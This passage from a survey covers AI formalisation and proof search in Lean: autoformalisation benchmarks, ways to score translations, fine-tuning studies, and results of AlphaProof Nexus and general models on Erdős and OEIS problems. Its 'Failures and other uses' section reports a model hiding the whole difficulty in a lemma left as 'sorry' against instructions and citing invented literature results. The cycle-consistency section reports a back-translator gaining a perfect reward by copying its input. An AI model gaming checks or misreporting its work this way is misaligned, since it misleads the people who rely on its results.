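
The largest improvement has been on theorems that someone has already stated in Lean, in projects where the supporting lemmas exist. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) tested systems on 248 theorems from two of RLMEval's projects, on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture and on lower bounds for statistical testing. They used easy mode and supplied the prose proofs. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model, the coding agent Claude Code proved 86.7%, their own Turing Agent 82.7%, and OpenAI's Codex CLI 74.6%. Each system could compile and revise its work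 before submitting one final answer.

The comparable figure from 2025 is 16.7%, the small prover's score in easy mode with prose proofs, not 10.3%. It covers all six projects, but Poiroux and colleagues rated the Freiman–Ruzsa project as one of the two hard ones, so an easier selection cannot explain the whole improvement. Memorisation might explain some of it, since the human proofs had been public for some time. The study also combined a newer model with an agent loop, so it does not show how much each contributed.

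*LAMP* gives a rough idea of how much the loop can add when the model stays the same. Kimi K2.6's score rose from 58.9% to 96.7% when it could plan, check its proofs in Lean and try again up to nine times. Most of the theorems in the test were fairly short, and the paper's authors built both the test and the library.

There is less evidence of progress where the auxiliary lemmas are missing, and little evidence on whether models can organise a whole project. The closest test of organisation is a software benchmark, *Vero* (2026), in which agents had to write programs across several Lean files and prove them correct. The best configuration completed 27 of 43 repositories, and the benchmark's developers attribute the remaining failures to difficulty organising work across a repository rather than to weakness at individual proofs.

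## Can training teach a model to state research mathematics correctly in Lean?

Training can help, but the gains so far are modest. In November 2026, researchers at Princeton reported training a mid-sized model on about 3,300 examples from research projects. In projects it had not trained on, the model then wrote 39% of theorem statements the way the projects' authors had, up from 30%. It got no better at stating what the source papers say. On textbook theorems, the newest general models do far better than models trained specifically to translate them.

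### A false statement that compiles

Most benchmarks supply the formal statement, but a mathematician with a new theorem has to write or check one with little help from Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows why in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. His example, with small changes of notation, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
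  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The formula reads "for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". But Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. It compiles anyway, because compiling establishes only that the formula makes sense as a claim, just as "7 is even" is a grammatical sentence. Lean will even accept a proof that the statement is false:

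```
example : ¬ FermatClaim := by
  intro h
  exact h 3 0 0 0 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes the statement under the name `h` and substitutes the four numbers into it. The tactic `norm_num` then checks that 3 ≤ 3 and that 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which contradicts `h`. Requiring a and b to be positive would repair the statement.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure suggests an error. A misformalisation that is true but weaker than the source is harder to notice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the Lean version includes only the inequality. In another problem, a mistranslated condition can never hold, so any conclusion can be proved from it. The paper's automatic checkers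 went through about 10,000 problems in five benchmarks and their variants and found 398 faults with a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample. Some of the variants overlap, so the total may include repeats.

A word-for-word translation into Lean can still misstate a theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." The empty set is compact, and no function attains a maximum on it, so a literal Lean version is false. The translator has to add that the set is non-empty, which most readers would assume without noticing. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

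### How to score a translation

The easiest measure to compute is the compile rate, the share of translations that Lean accepts. Every correct translation compiles, but so do many wrong ones. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a file that compiled even though the model had defined "congruent number" as `True`, and another that compiled but stated only one direction of an equivalence.

Many researchers therefore ask a language model to compare the Lean with the prose. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule matched the majority view of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. The reviewers agreed with 44 of its 46 acceptances and 10 of its 13 rejections, so it was too strict slightly more often than it was too lenient.

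A strict judge becomes a problem as translators improve. Suppose a share e of the compiling translations are wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the correct ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If a system gets 30% of its translations wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors, but if it gets only 1% wrong, just 8% are. Most rejections seem to have been the judge's mistakes when GPT-5.2 graded two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only 4 translation errors among 54 rejections. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, but Lean also proved nine pairs of translations equivalent after GPT-5.2 had given the two translations in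 each pair different grades.

If someone has already written a trusted formal statement, Lean can compare it with the new one. The obvious test is to prove that each implies the other, but this accepts any two theorems that Lean can prove. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational" pass:

```
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
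  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

Each `fun _ =>` takes a proof of one statement but proves the other without using it. Better provers can do this for more pairs, which makes the test less reliable.

One remedy is to limit what the equivalence proof may do. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEq+, which tries to prove each statement from the other using a fixed list of strategies meant to make use of the statement it starts from. On textbook statements, Li and colleagues found that 96% of the pairs BEq+ accepted were equivalent, but it missed 38% of the equivalent pairs. It also accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs they had assembled to expose weaknesses. A rejection means only that BEq+ found no proof, as *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) also notes.

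Li and colleagues instead examine the finished proof. They allow four kinds of step: rearranging the logic, rewriting with an equation or equivalence from the library, changing variables, and weakening a claim. When they let GPT-5.6 Sol prove equivalence by any method, it proved both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. Their audit rejected all 45 proofs. When the prompt asked for faithful proofs, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. But comparing a statement with a reference can't catch mistakes in the reference, and Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements in ProofNet, the set of textbook theorems.

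Longer theorems are harder to score. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks each of 178 postgraduate and research-level theorems into simpler consequences, called shadows. For example, a theorem of the form "A implies B and C" has the shadows "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. Mathematicians then judged a set of translations that compiled by hand. In the table, precision is the share of the measure's accepted translations that the mathematicians also accepted, and recall is the share of correct translations that the measure accepted.

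| Measure | Precision, ShadowBench | Recall, ShadowBench | Precision, ProofNet | Recall, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 17.8% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Language models as judges | 23.5% | 9.3% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| BEq+ | 40.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |

The older measures work tolerably on textbook theorems and badly on longer ones. On ShadowBench, language-model judges agreed with mathematicians 78.5% of the time and BEq+ 80.6%. Only 17.8% of the translations were correct, so a measure that rejected everything would have agreed 82.2% of the time. The shadows did much better, but someone has to prepare them for each theorem from a trusted formal version, so they can test a translator but can't check the translation of a new theorem.

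### Training a translator

A model learns to translate prose into Lean from paired examples, which are scarce. Models are better at translating Lean into prose, so some developers start with Lean and have a model write the prose. Poiroux and colleagues describe MMA, a dataset made by having GPT-4 translate Mathlib into ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues report that Herald, the translator in the TopoAlign experiment, also learned from Mathlib with added prose. The Lean in such pairs is reliable, but the prose is written to describe it, and a research paper may state its theorem quite differently.

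Other developers start from prose and filter the results. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) trained a model to call the Lean compiler and a panel of language-model judges and revise its translation in response. The project also released 750,000 synthetic formal statements. *ReForm* (2025) trained a model to check the meaning of its own translations and correct them, using reinforcement learning based on both compilation and meaning.

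These specialised models have not kept up with general ones. Zhang and colleagues tested several systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. Under their grading rule, the specialised translators, including Herald, got 10% to 14% right with one attempt. Two specialised provers got 5% to 6%, and they often wrote proofs instead of following the instructions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 20% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each got 83%, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training, but the books contain no official Lean versions. Herald's low score doesn't show that training on pairs is useless, because size also matters and Herald has only 7 billion parameters.

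The same study tested what each of three tools added to GPT-5.2. With only the compiler and its error messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted as faithful from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled with the wrong meaning also rose, from 9 to 76. Drafts from Herald added one percentage point on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

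One of the agent's mistakes was in translating the statement that a non-empty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version but does not contain the identity. The three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which shows that a careful reader can miss such a mistake.

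A reward for compiling would strengthen translations like this along with the good ones. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, tried to reward meaning instead. One model translates a statement s into Lean, a second translates the Lean back into prose, and the reward measures how close the result is to the original:

reward = cos(e(s), e(g(f(s)))).

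Here f is the translator, g is the back-translator, and e is a standard model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Shebzukhov first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, on about 75,000 pairs, then trained it with this reward using GRPO. The average score rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on held-out problems and from 0.422 to 0.561 on PutnamBench.

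These gains are hard to interpret because they were measured with the same score that training rewarded. Shebzukhov did not report whether the translations compiled or whether a person would accept them. He also found that when the supposed Lean looked enough like English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original sentence word for word, which gave a useless translation a perfect reward.

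Choosing better among a model's attempts can improve accuracy without any training. Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each ProofNet statement 50 times, discarded the versions that did not compile and automatically selected one of the rest. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 45.1%. They found that a correct translation was often among the attempts but was hard to recognise.

### Learning from research projects

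In the Princeton study *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) observe that good Lean often departs from the paper it formalises. The person writing the Lean may generalise a definition so that a Mathlib lemma applies, or add a hypothesis that the paper leaves implicit. Khaitan and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to make these changes from examples.

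The researchers started with 832 public Lean repositories of research-level mathematics and kept 171 after removing those with problems such as incomplete code or misformalised results. They recorded where the Lean in these repositories differs from its source. In each training example, the model is given the beginning of the project's file and the passage from the paper, and has to write the corresponding definition, statement or proof from the project. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, on 3,256 of these examples. They used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training took about 8.5 hours on one GPU and used no compiler messages.

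The test had 645 tasks from 27 projects that were not in the fine-tuning data: 145 definitions, 250 theorem statements and 250 proofs. Half of these projects had more than about 10,000 lines of Lean. Each model had one attempt at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol made two judgments about each definition and statement: whether it correctly stated the paper's passage, and whether it was mathematically the same as the project's version. For proofs, the tested model received the project's statement, so its proof only had to compile.

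| Model | Statements that compile | Statements that agree with the paper | Statements that match the project's | Proofs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4% | 36.0% | 30.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.7% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.0% | 25.6% | 22.0% | 9.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-32B | 78.4% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 24.4% |

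Fine-tuning raised the share of matching statements by 8.8 points (95% interval 3.6 to 14.0) and the share of completed proofs by 9.2 points (4.8 to 13.6). The fine-tuned model produced more matching statements than any other model tested, including gpt-oss-120b, which is over four times its size. The share of matching definitions rose from 13.1% to 16.6%, which could be due to chance.

Matching the project's statement is an imperfect test of correctness. In one task, the paper mentions only "elementary log-factorial bounds", and the project's lemma is that (2k)! ≤ (2k)^(2k) for every k ≥ 1. The model without fine-tuning wrote that n! ≤ nⁿ for every n, which is true and implies the project's lemma, but it counted as a mismatch. The fine-tuned model matched 22 more statements than the original model. The gain was 13 among statements that also agreed with the paper and 9 among statements that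 the judge thought did not fully express the passage, often because the passage covered several lemmas at once.

So the model mainly learned to make the same choices as formalisers. This helps contributors to a project, where later proofs may depend on the exact form of a lemma. It may also make some statements more correct, since the project's version can include a hypothesis that the paper omits and the judge misses when it sees only the paper. But training produced no measured improvement in whether the formal statements match the paper's meaning.

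Goedel-Prover-32B, which was trained to write proofs, compiled the most statements and completed the most proofs, but matched fewer than three statements in ten. Khaitan and colleagues treat this as evidence that solving isolated problems is different from writing inside a project. That is fair, but the prover's training may have helped a little with statements too. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, matched 22.0%. The improvement came entirely from compiling more often. Among the statements that compiled, about 38% matched for Qwen3-32B and 37% for the prover. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on project code raised that share from 41% to 56%, even though slightly fewer statements compiled, so this training seems to have taught the model which statement to write.

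The researchers also tried to teach the differences directly. They sorted the differences into 17 types, such as a changed hypothesis or a more detailed proof, and trained another copy of Qwen3.8-27B to name the type and explain the change without showing it the Lean. On new projects, it predicted the types no better than always guessing the most common one. When asked to write Lean, it matched 30.8% of statements, essentially the same as the original model, and fewer of its statements compiled. Telling the models the correct type in advance also made little difference.

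The copy trained on labels had only 920 examples, so Khaitan and colleagues trained another on 920 examples of actual Lean. The new copy completed 17.2% of proofs, compared with 14.4% for the copy trained on labels. It matched 32.8% of statements, and the difference between the two copies on this measure is small enough to be chance. A clear gain in matching statements appeared only with all 3,256 examples, which suggests that more project code might help further.

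Every training example came from a place where the Lean departs from the paper, and the researchers did not train a copy of the model on ordinary code from the same projects. The departures may therefore not have mattered, and any Lean from research projects might have worked as well.

The results also come from mid-sized open models that had one attempt and saw no error messages, so an agent that can compile and revise would do better on proofs. A language model judged the statements. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with 94% of its decisions on whether a statement matched the project but only 83% of its decisions on whether it agreed with the paper, so the finding of no change in agreement with the paper is less certain. The researchers fine-tuned only one model this way and did not test the strongest general models, so it is not known whether those would benefit from the same examples.

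### What the source leaves unsaid

Experts make mistakes in formal statements too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent papers. They reviewed every statement, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another 7 cases, the paper itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. By October 2026, Formal Conjectures, a collection of mostly open problems, had 3,604 statements, and its contributors had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations.

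Some of the difficulty comes from how mathematicians write. Browning and colleagues found that authors may not say whether a function has to be measurable, or which of several meanings of "solution" they intend for a differential equation. When the researchers could not tell, they asked the authors. Some of Paul Erdős's open problems are ambiguous in the same way. A model trained on many projects may learn a field's conventions, but it can't recover what an author meant if the text leaves it unclear.

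Many theorems also need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Browning and colleagues rated the main results of 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be to state in Lean, with 5 meaning that the definitions alone would take a major research project. They rated 74 of the papers 4 or 5 and formalised none of those. Of the 50 they formalised, 36 had the easiest rating, meaning that Mathlib already contained every definition needed. They describe many theorems in symplectic geometry and several other fields as essentially impossible to state for now.

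A model can write the missing definitions, but then someone has to check those too. Buzzard's example is a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. In November 2026, that statement depended on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

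## Has proof search in Lean solved open problems?

By May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, had solved nine open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. General models using Lean as a tool have since settled harder ones, including a question Erdős first asked in 1931. Success is still rare on the hardest problems, and the best model solved only 2 of 68 in a controlled test. Specialised provers contributed little to these results. A general model working with a mathematician also produced the most famous proof of 2026, that of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean seems to have been used mainly to check it.

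### Found in Lean or found in prose

A model can find a proof while it writes Lean, using the error messages and the remaining goals to decide what to try next. In that case, the checker may help to find the proof. A model can also find a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which a person or another model then translates into Lean. Lean then only confirms the proof, and training on Lean could have helped with the discovery only by making the model better at mathematics in general. There is little evidence of that.

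A system that has to submit its proof in Lean usually also reasons in prose, and it may work out the whole argument before it writes any code.

### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) tested how often a search in Lean can settle open problems. The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and marks the parts the system may edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. If a session ends before the proof is complete, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session continues from there. A separate program checks that the finished proof still proves the original theorem and adds no axioms.

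The full system adds AlphaProof and a shared pool of unfinished proofs to this loop. AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised prover, tries to fill individual gaps and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. Ten copies of the loop work on the pool in parallel. Lean can check whether a proof is finished but can't rank unfinished proofs by promise, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them seven at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons give each unfinished proof a rating like a chess player's, and the system works mostly on those with high ratings.

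The team ran the full system on all 353 Erdős statements that the Formal Conjectures collection contained in early February 2026, giving up on a problem after 3,000 sessions. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes the cost of the 344 failures, which the team describes as itself significant. The team did not select the problems, but volunteers had already formalised them, so the set favours problems that are easy to state in Lean.

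The count of nine open problems is generous, because the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which four are clearly resolved, according to *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). (Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems.) Problem 12 has three parts, and the system settled two. On problem 138 it proved only a variant that Erdős had also posed. Some of the problems were also closer to a solution than their age suggests. Problem 12 dates from 1970, but once the proofs were public, mathematicians noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both of the parts the system settled. Problem 846 turned out to follow from an argument that three mathematicians had already published.

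Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N such that any colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains a run of k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Erdős asked whether W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. The system's proof starts with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that has no such run. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, making each red unless that would complete a red run of k + 1, and blue otherwise. This fails only if some new number n would complete both a red run with spacing r and a blue run with spacing b. Because the original colouring has no run of k, each of these runs must include an added number before n, so r and b are less than k. But then n − rb belongs to both runs and would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible. So W(k + 1) − W(k) is at least k.

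### The run on problem 125

Let A be the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Problem 125, open since 1996, is whether the sums of one member of A and one member of B make up a positive share of all numbers.

The first formal version interpreted "density" as natural density, the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that are such sums. This limit may not exist, so a negative answer could mean only that the share keeps fluctuating. After the system solved this version, mathematicians amended the question to ask about lower density, which always exists and is roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to. The system solved the amended version too.

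In the paper's example session, Gemini reasoned for about five minutes, answered no, and outlined a proof in several lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth. That lemma, that the lower density of the sums is zero, was essentially the whole problem. Gemini then split it into smaller lemmas. One was that the ratio of some power of 3 to some power of 4 is as close to 1 as desired, and another described the gaps between sums at that scale. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the three remaining goals in under three minutes.

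The proof uses powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The last five base-3 digits of a number in A contribute at most 121, and the last four base-4 digits of a number in B contribute at most 85. Their sum is at most 206, so it cannot reach the top 15% of a block of 243 numbers. The higher digits only decide which block a sum falls in, apart from a small shift because 243 and 256 are not quite equal. This shift grows with larger numbers, so the proof then uses powers whose ratio is closer to 1. Such powers always exist because log 4 / log 3 is irrational. Each move to a larger scale multiplies the share of numbers that are sums by at most 0.99, so enough moves make that share as small as one likes.

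Mathematicians discussing the proof on the Erdős problems website noted that it leaves open whether the share converges to zero or keeps rising again and never settles.

In this session, Gemini, a general model, found the decisive way to split the problem, and AlphaProof, a specialised prover, proved the parts. AlphaProof's training saved Gemini some work, but the example doesn't show whether Gemini could have proved the parts without it.

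### How much the specialised prover added

To find out, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried four versions of the system on the nine statements: the loop of Gemini and Lean alone, with AlphaProof added, with the shared pool of unfinished proofs added, and with both. The two versions with the shared pool had ten tries at each problem, and in each try ten copies of the loop worked together. The other two had 100 independent tries, which the researchers grouped afterwards to estimate what teams of up to ten would have achieved for the same money.

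The plain loop solved all nine. In detailed results for six of the nine, adding AlphaProof made no clear difference on four and made the search more efficient on problem 125 and part (ii) of problem 12. The full system cost two to five times less than the simpler versions on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the others. AlphaProof alone did not noticeably help with problem 138, so the saving there probably came from the shared pool.

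With 100 tries at each problem, the plain loop solved none of the nine when the weaker Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.0 Flash also solved none with AlphaProof's help. AlphaProof on its own failed on all nine, even with about 64 hours of computing on Google's AI chips per problem, more than twice what it typically used inside the full system. The system therefore needed the strong general model to solve these nine problems, but not the specialised prover.

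The comparison is seriously limited because it covers only problems that the full system had already solved. If the team had run the plain loop on all 353 problems, the loop might have missed some of the nine in a single pass, or solved others that the full system missed. AlphaProof also ran in a low-compute search mode, without the training on variants of a problem that it had used at the 2024 olympiad.

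It is also unclear how much Lean helped, because the experiment included no version that worked only in prose. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the plain loop's success to better general models and to Lean's feedback, which keeps a model's reasoning accurate. That is plausible, but their experiment varied only the model. Gemini must also have learned Lean during training to write these proofs, and no version of the experiment isolates the effect of that.

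### Failures and other uses

The team examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of problems that the system had not solved. Often the model had moved the entire difficulty into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. It did this even when instructed not to. In several other cases, the proof relied on unproved lemmas that the model described as known results from the literature, but the researchers searched for these results and found that the model had invented them. A reader could easily overlook either problem in a long prose proof, whereas in Lean both leave a visible `sorry`.

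The system did better on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini picked 500 that it judged interesting, suitable for automated proof and not famous, then translated them into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that its formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. Eight conjectures were dropped because of a change in Lean. Of the remaining 492, the system proved 44 that human reviewers judged correctly formalised and previously unproved.

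Mathematicians also used it on problems from their own fields. Gergely Bérczi was the first, and he chose suitable problems and checked the solutions, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. In algebraic geometry, the system solved two of four open problems, one of which had been well known for about 15 years. In optimisation, the researchers left the schedule of an algorithm's parameters blank in the Lean file. The system found a new schedule and proved that the algorithm converges faster than the best earlier result had shown.

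Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green took more human help. It asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. The system first settled the question for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, and the system could not immediately solve that version. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, which the researchers stated in Lean and the system proved correct.

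### General models on open problems

Newer tests leave out the specialised prover. In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose models the same 492 conjectures, along with a command line, a text editor, Lean and some mathematical software. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (about 30%), GPT-5.5 about 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 22%, each with one attempt and at most $50 per conjecture. Each success cost $6 to $10 on average, compared with roughly $10 for Nexus.

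The gap between 147 and 44 exists partly because Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model in Nexus. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because human reviewers had approved the 44 but nobody reviewed the formal statements behind the 147, and faulty statements tend to be easier to settle. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude's proofs with comparator, the stricter checking tool, the total fell to 144, mainly because five of the formal statements had an unusual defect.

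Across the models, a tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures resolved by about ten percentage points. On a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 with a limit of $200 per conjecture. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate agent that could delegate work to copies of itself.

Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the sequence's encyclopedia entry lists no links or references. The results show that a general model can cheaply settle questions that nobody had answered, but not that the questions were hard.

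FrontierMath Erdős tests models on harder problems. Bloom selected 68 conjectures whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Five models each had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while the other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none.

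| Problems | System | Solved | Limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 9 | 3,000 sessions |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 | – |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 | $50 |
| 100 of the OEIS conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | 44 | $200 |
| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 | $300 |

In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more of the 68 problems, for a total of five. One was the problem from 1931, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Sets of powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra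 disproved this by constructing sets whose largest member is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

Success seems to depend more on the choice of problem than on luck. Astra solved two benchmark problems, one in all six attempts and the other in all four. But it made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five on each, and solved none. Together, these attempts cost over $220,000.

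In such a test, Lean lets the organisers accept a proof without asking experts to check it, and pose almost any problem they can state formally. But a model might find a correct argument and then fail to formalise it, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. Better training in Lean could raise the scores even if that ability did not improve.

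*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of the same name that tracks open problems over time, and reports that 1,642 of its 7,559 entries are open statements. The project also fixed a set of 100 open statements as a permanent test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus all scored zero on it in early runs with modest budgets. The project has since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Of these, 13 have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three had already been solved in the literature before the test began.

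A companion set contains 100 statements that are not open. Half are solved research problems and half are simpler, including checks that definitions behave as intended. It allows a more direct comparison of training with tools:

| System | Without tools | With Lean as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | – | 38% |
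| AlphaProof | – | 48.7% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (development version) | – | 66% |

AlphaProof has only 3 billion parameters, yet it proved more than any general model working without tools, so its training on Lean had a large effect. But letting a general model run Lean and revise its work added 29 to 36 points, enough to overtake AlphaProof. The Nexus result shows that the two approaches can be combined, although Claude Opus 5 did about as well without a specialised prover.

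### Proofs found in prose and checked in Lean

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, wrote prose proofs of several Erdős problems. Aristotle, Harmonic's hybrid prover, then formalised them in Lean. Its training on Lean helped with the formalisation, but not with finding the arguments. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. Problem 397 had appeared in a Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2012. Problem 728 was open, but it was a minor question that could be solved with known methods.

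Aristotle has also found a proof by searching for it directly, after the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave it the Formal Conjectures version of Erdős problem 124. The formal statement mistakenly included an extra assumption, but the proof did not use it. This success is better evidence for training on Lean than the January proofs because Aristotle searches in Lean, though it also plans in prose and nobody has separated how much each contributed.

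Systems that write proofs in prose can solve open problems without Lean. Liu reports that Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that writes and revises proofs in prose, solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. Nexus solved nine out of 353, which is a higher rate, but this does not show that searching in Lean works better, because the two systems used different models and different selections of problems, and Nexus's nine include parts and variants of problems.

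On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and published a Lean certificate for each. The results came from Astra, a general model that the company had not yet released. One showed that there is a group that is not sofic, meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate it in a certain sense. Another disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines that group.

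These problems are much more important than most of those in the OEIS set. The certificates establish that the formal statements have proofs, but not how Astra found them. Liu reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. We cannot determine from a Lean file whether that happened, or whether Astra would have found the same arguments without training on Lean.

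Lean was clearly not essential to some discoveries. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, and the counterexample is an explicit formula of degree 7. Other researchers verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. Formal Conjectures had already published a Lean statement of the conjecture, so contributors could also check the counterexample against a statement not tailored to it.

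### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known of these results is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all of them have real part 1/2.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The public proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

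With a proof that long, everything depends on the statement. Fortunately, Mathlib already had one. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
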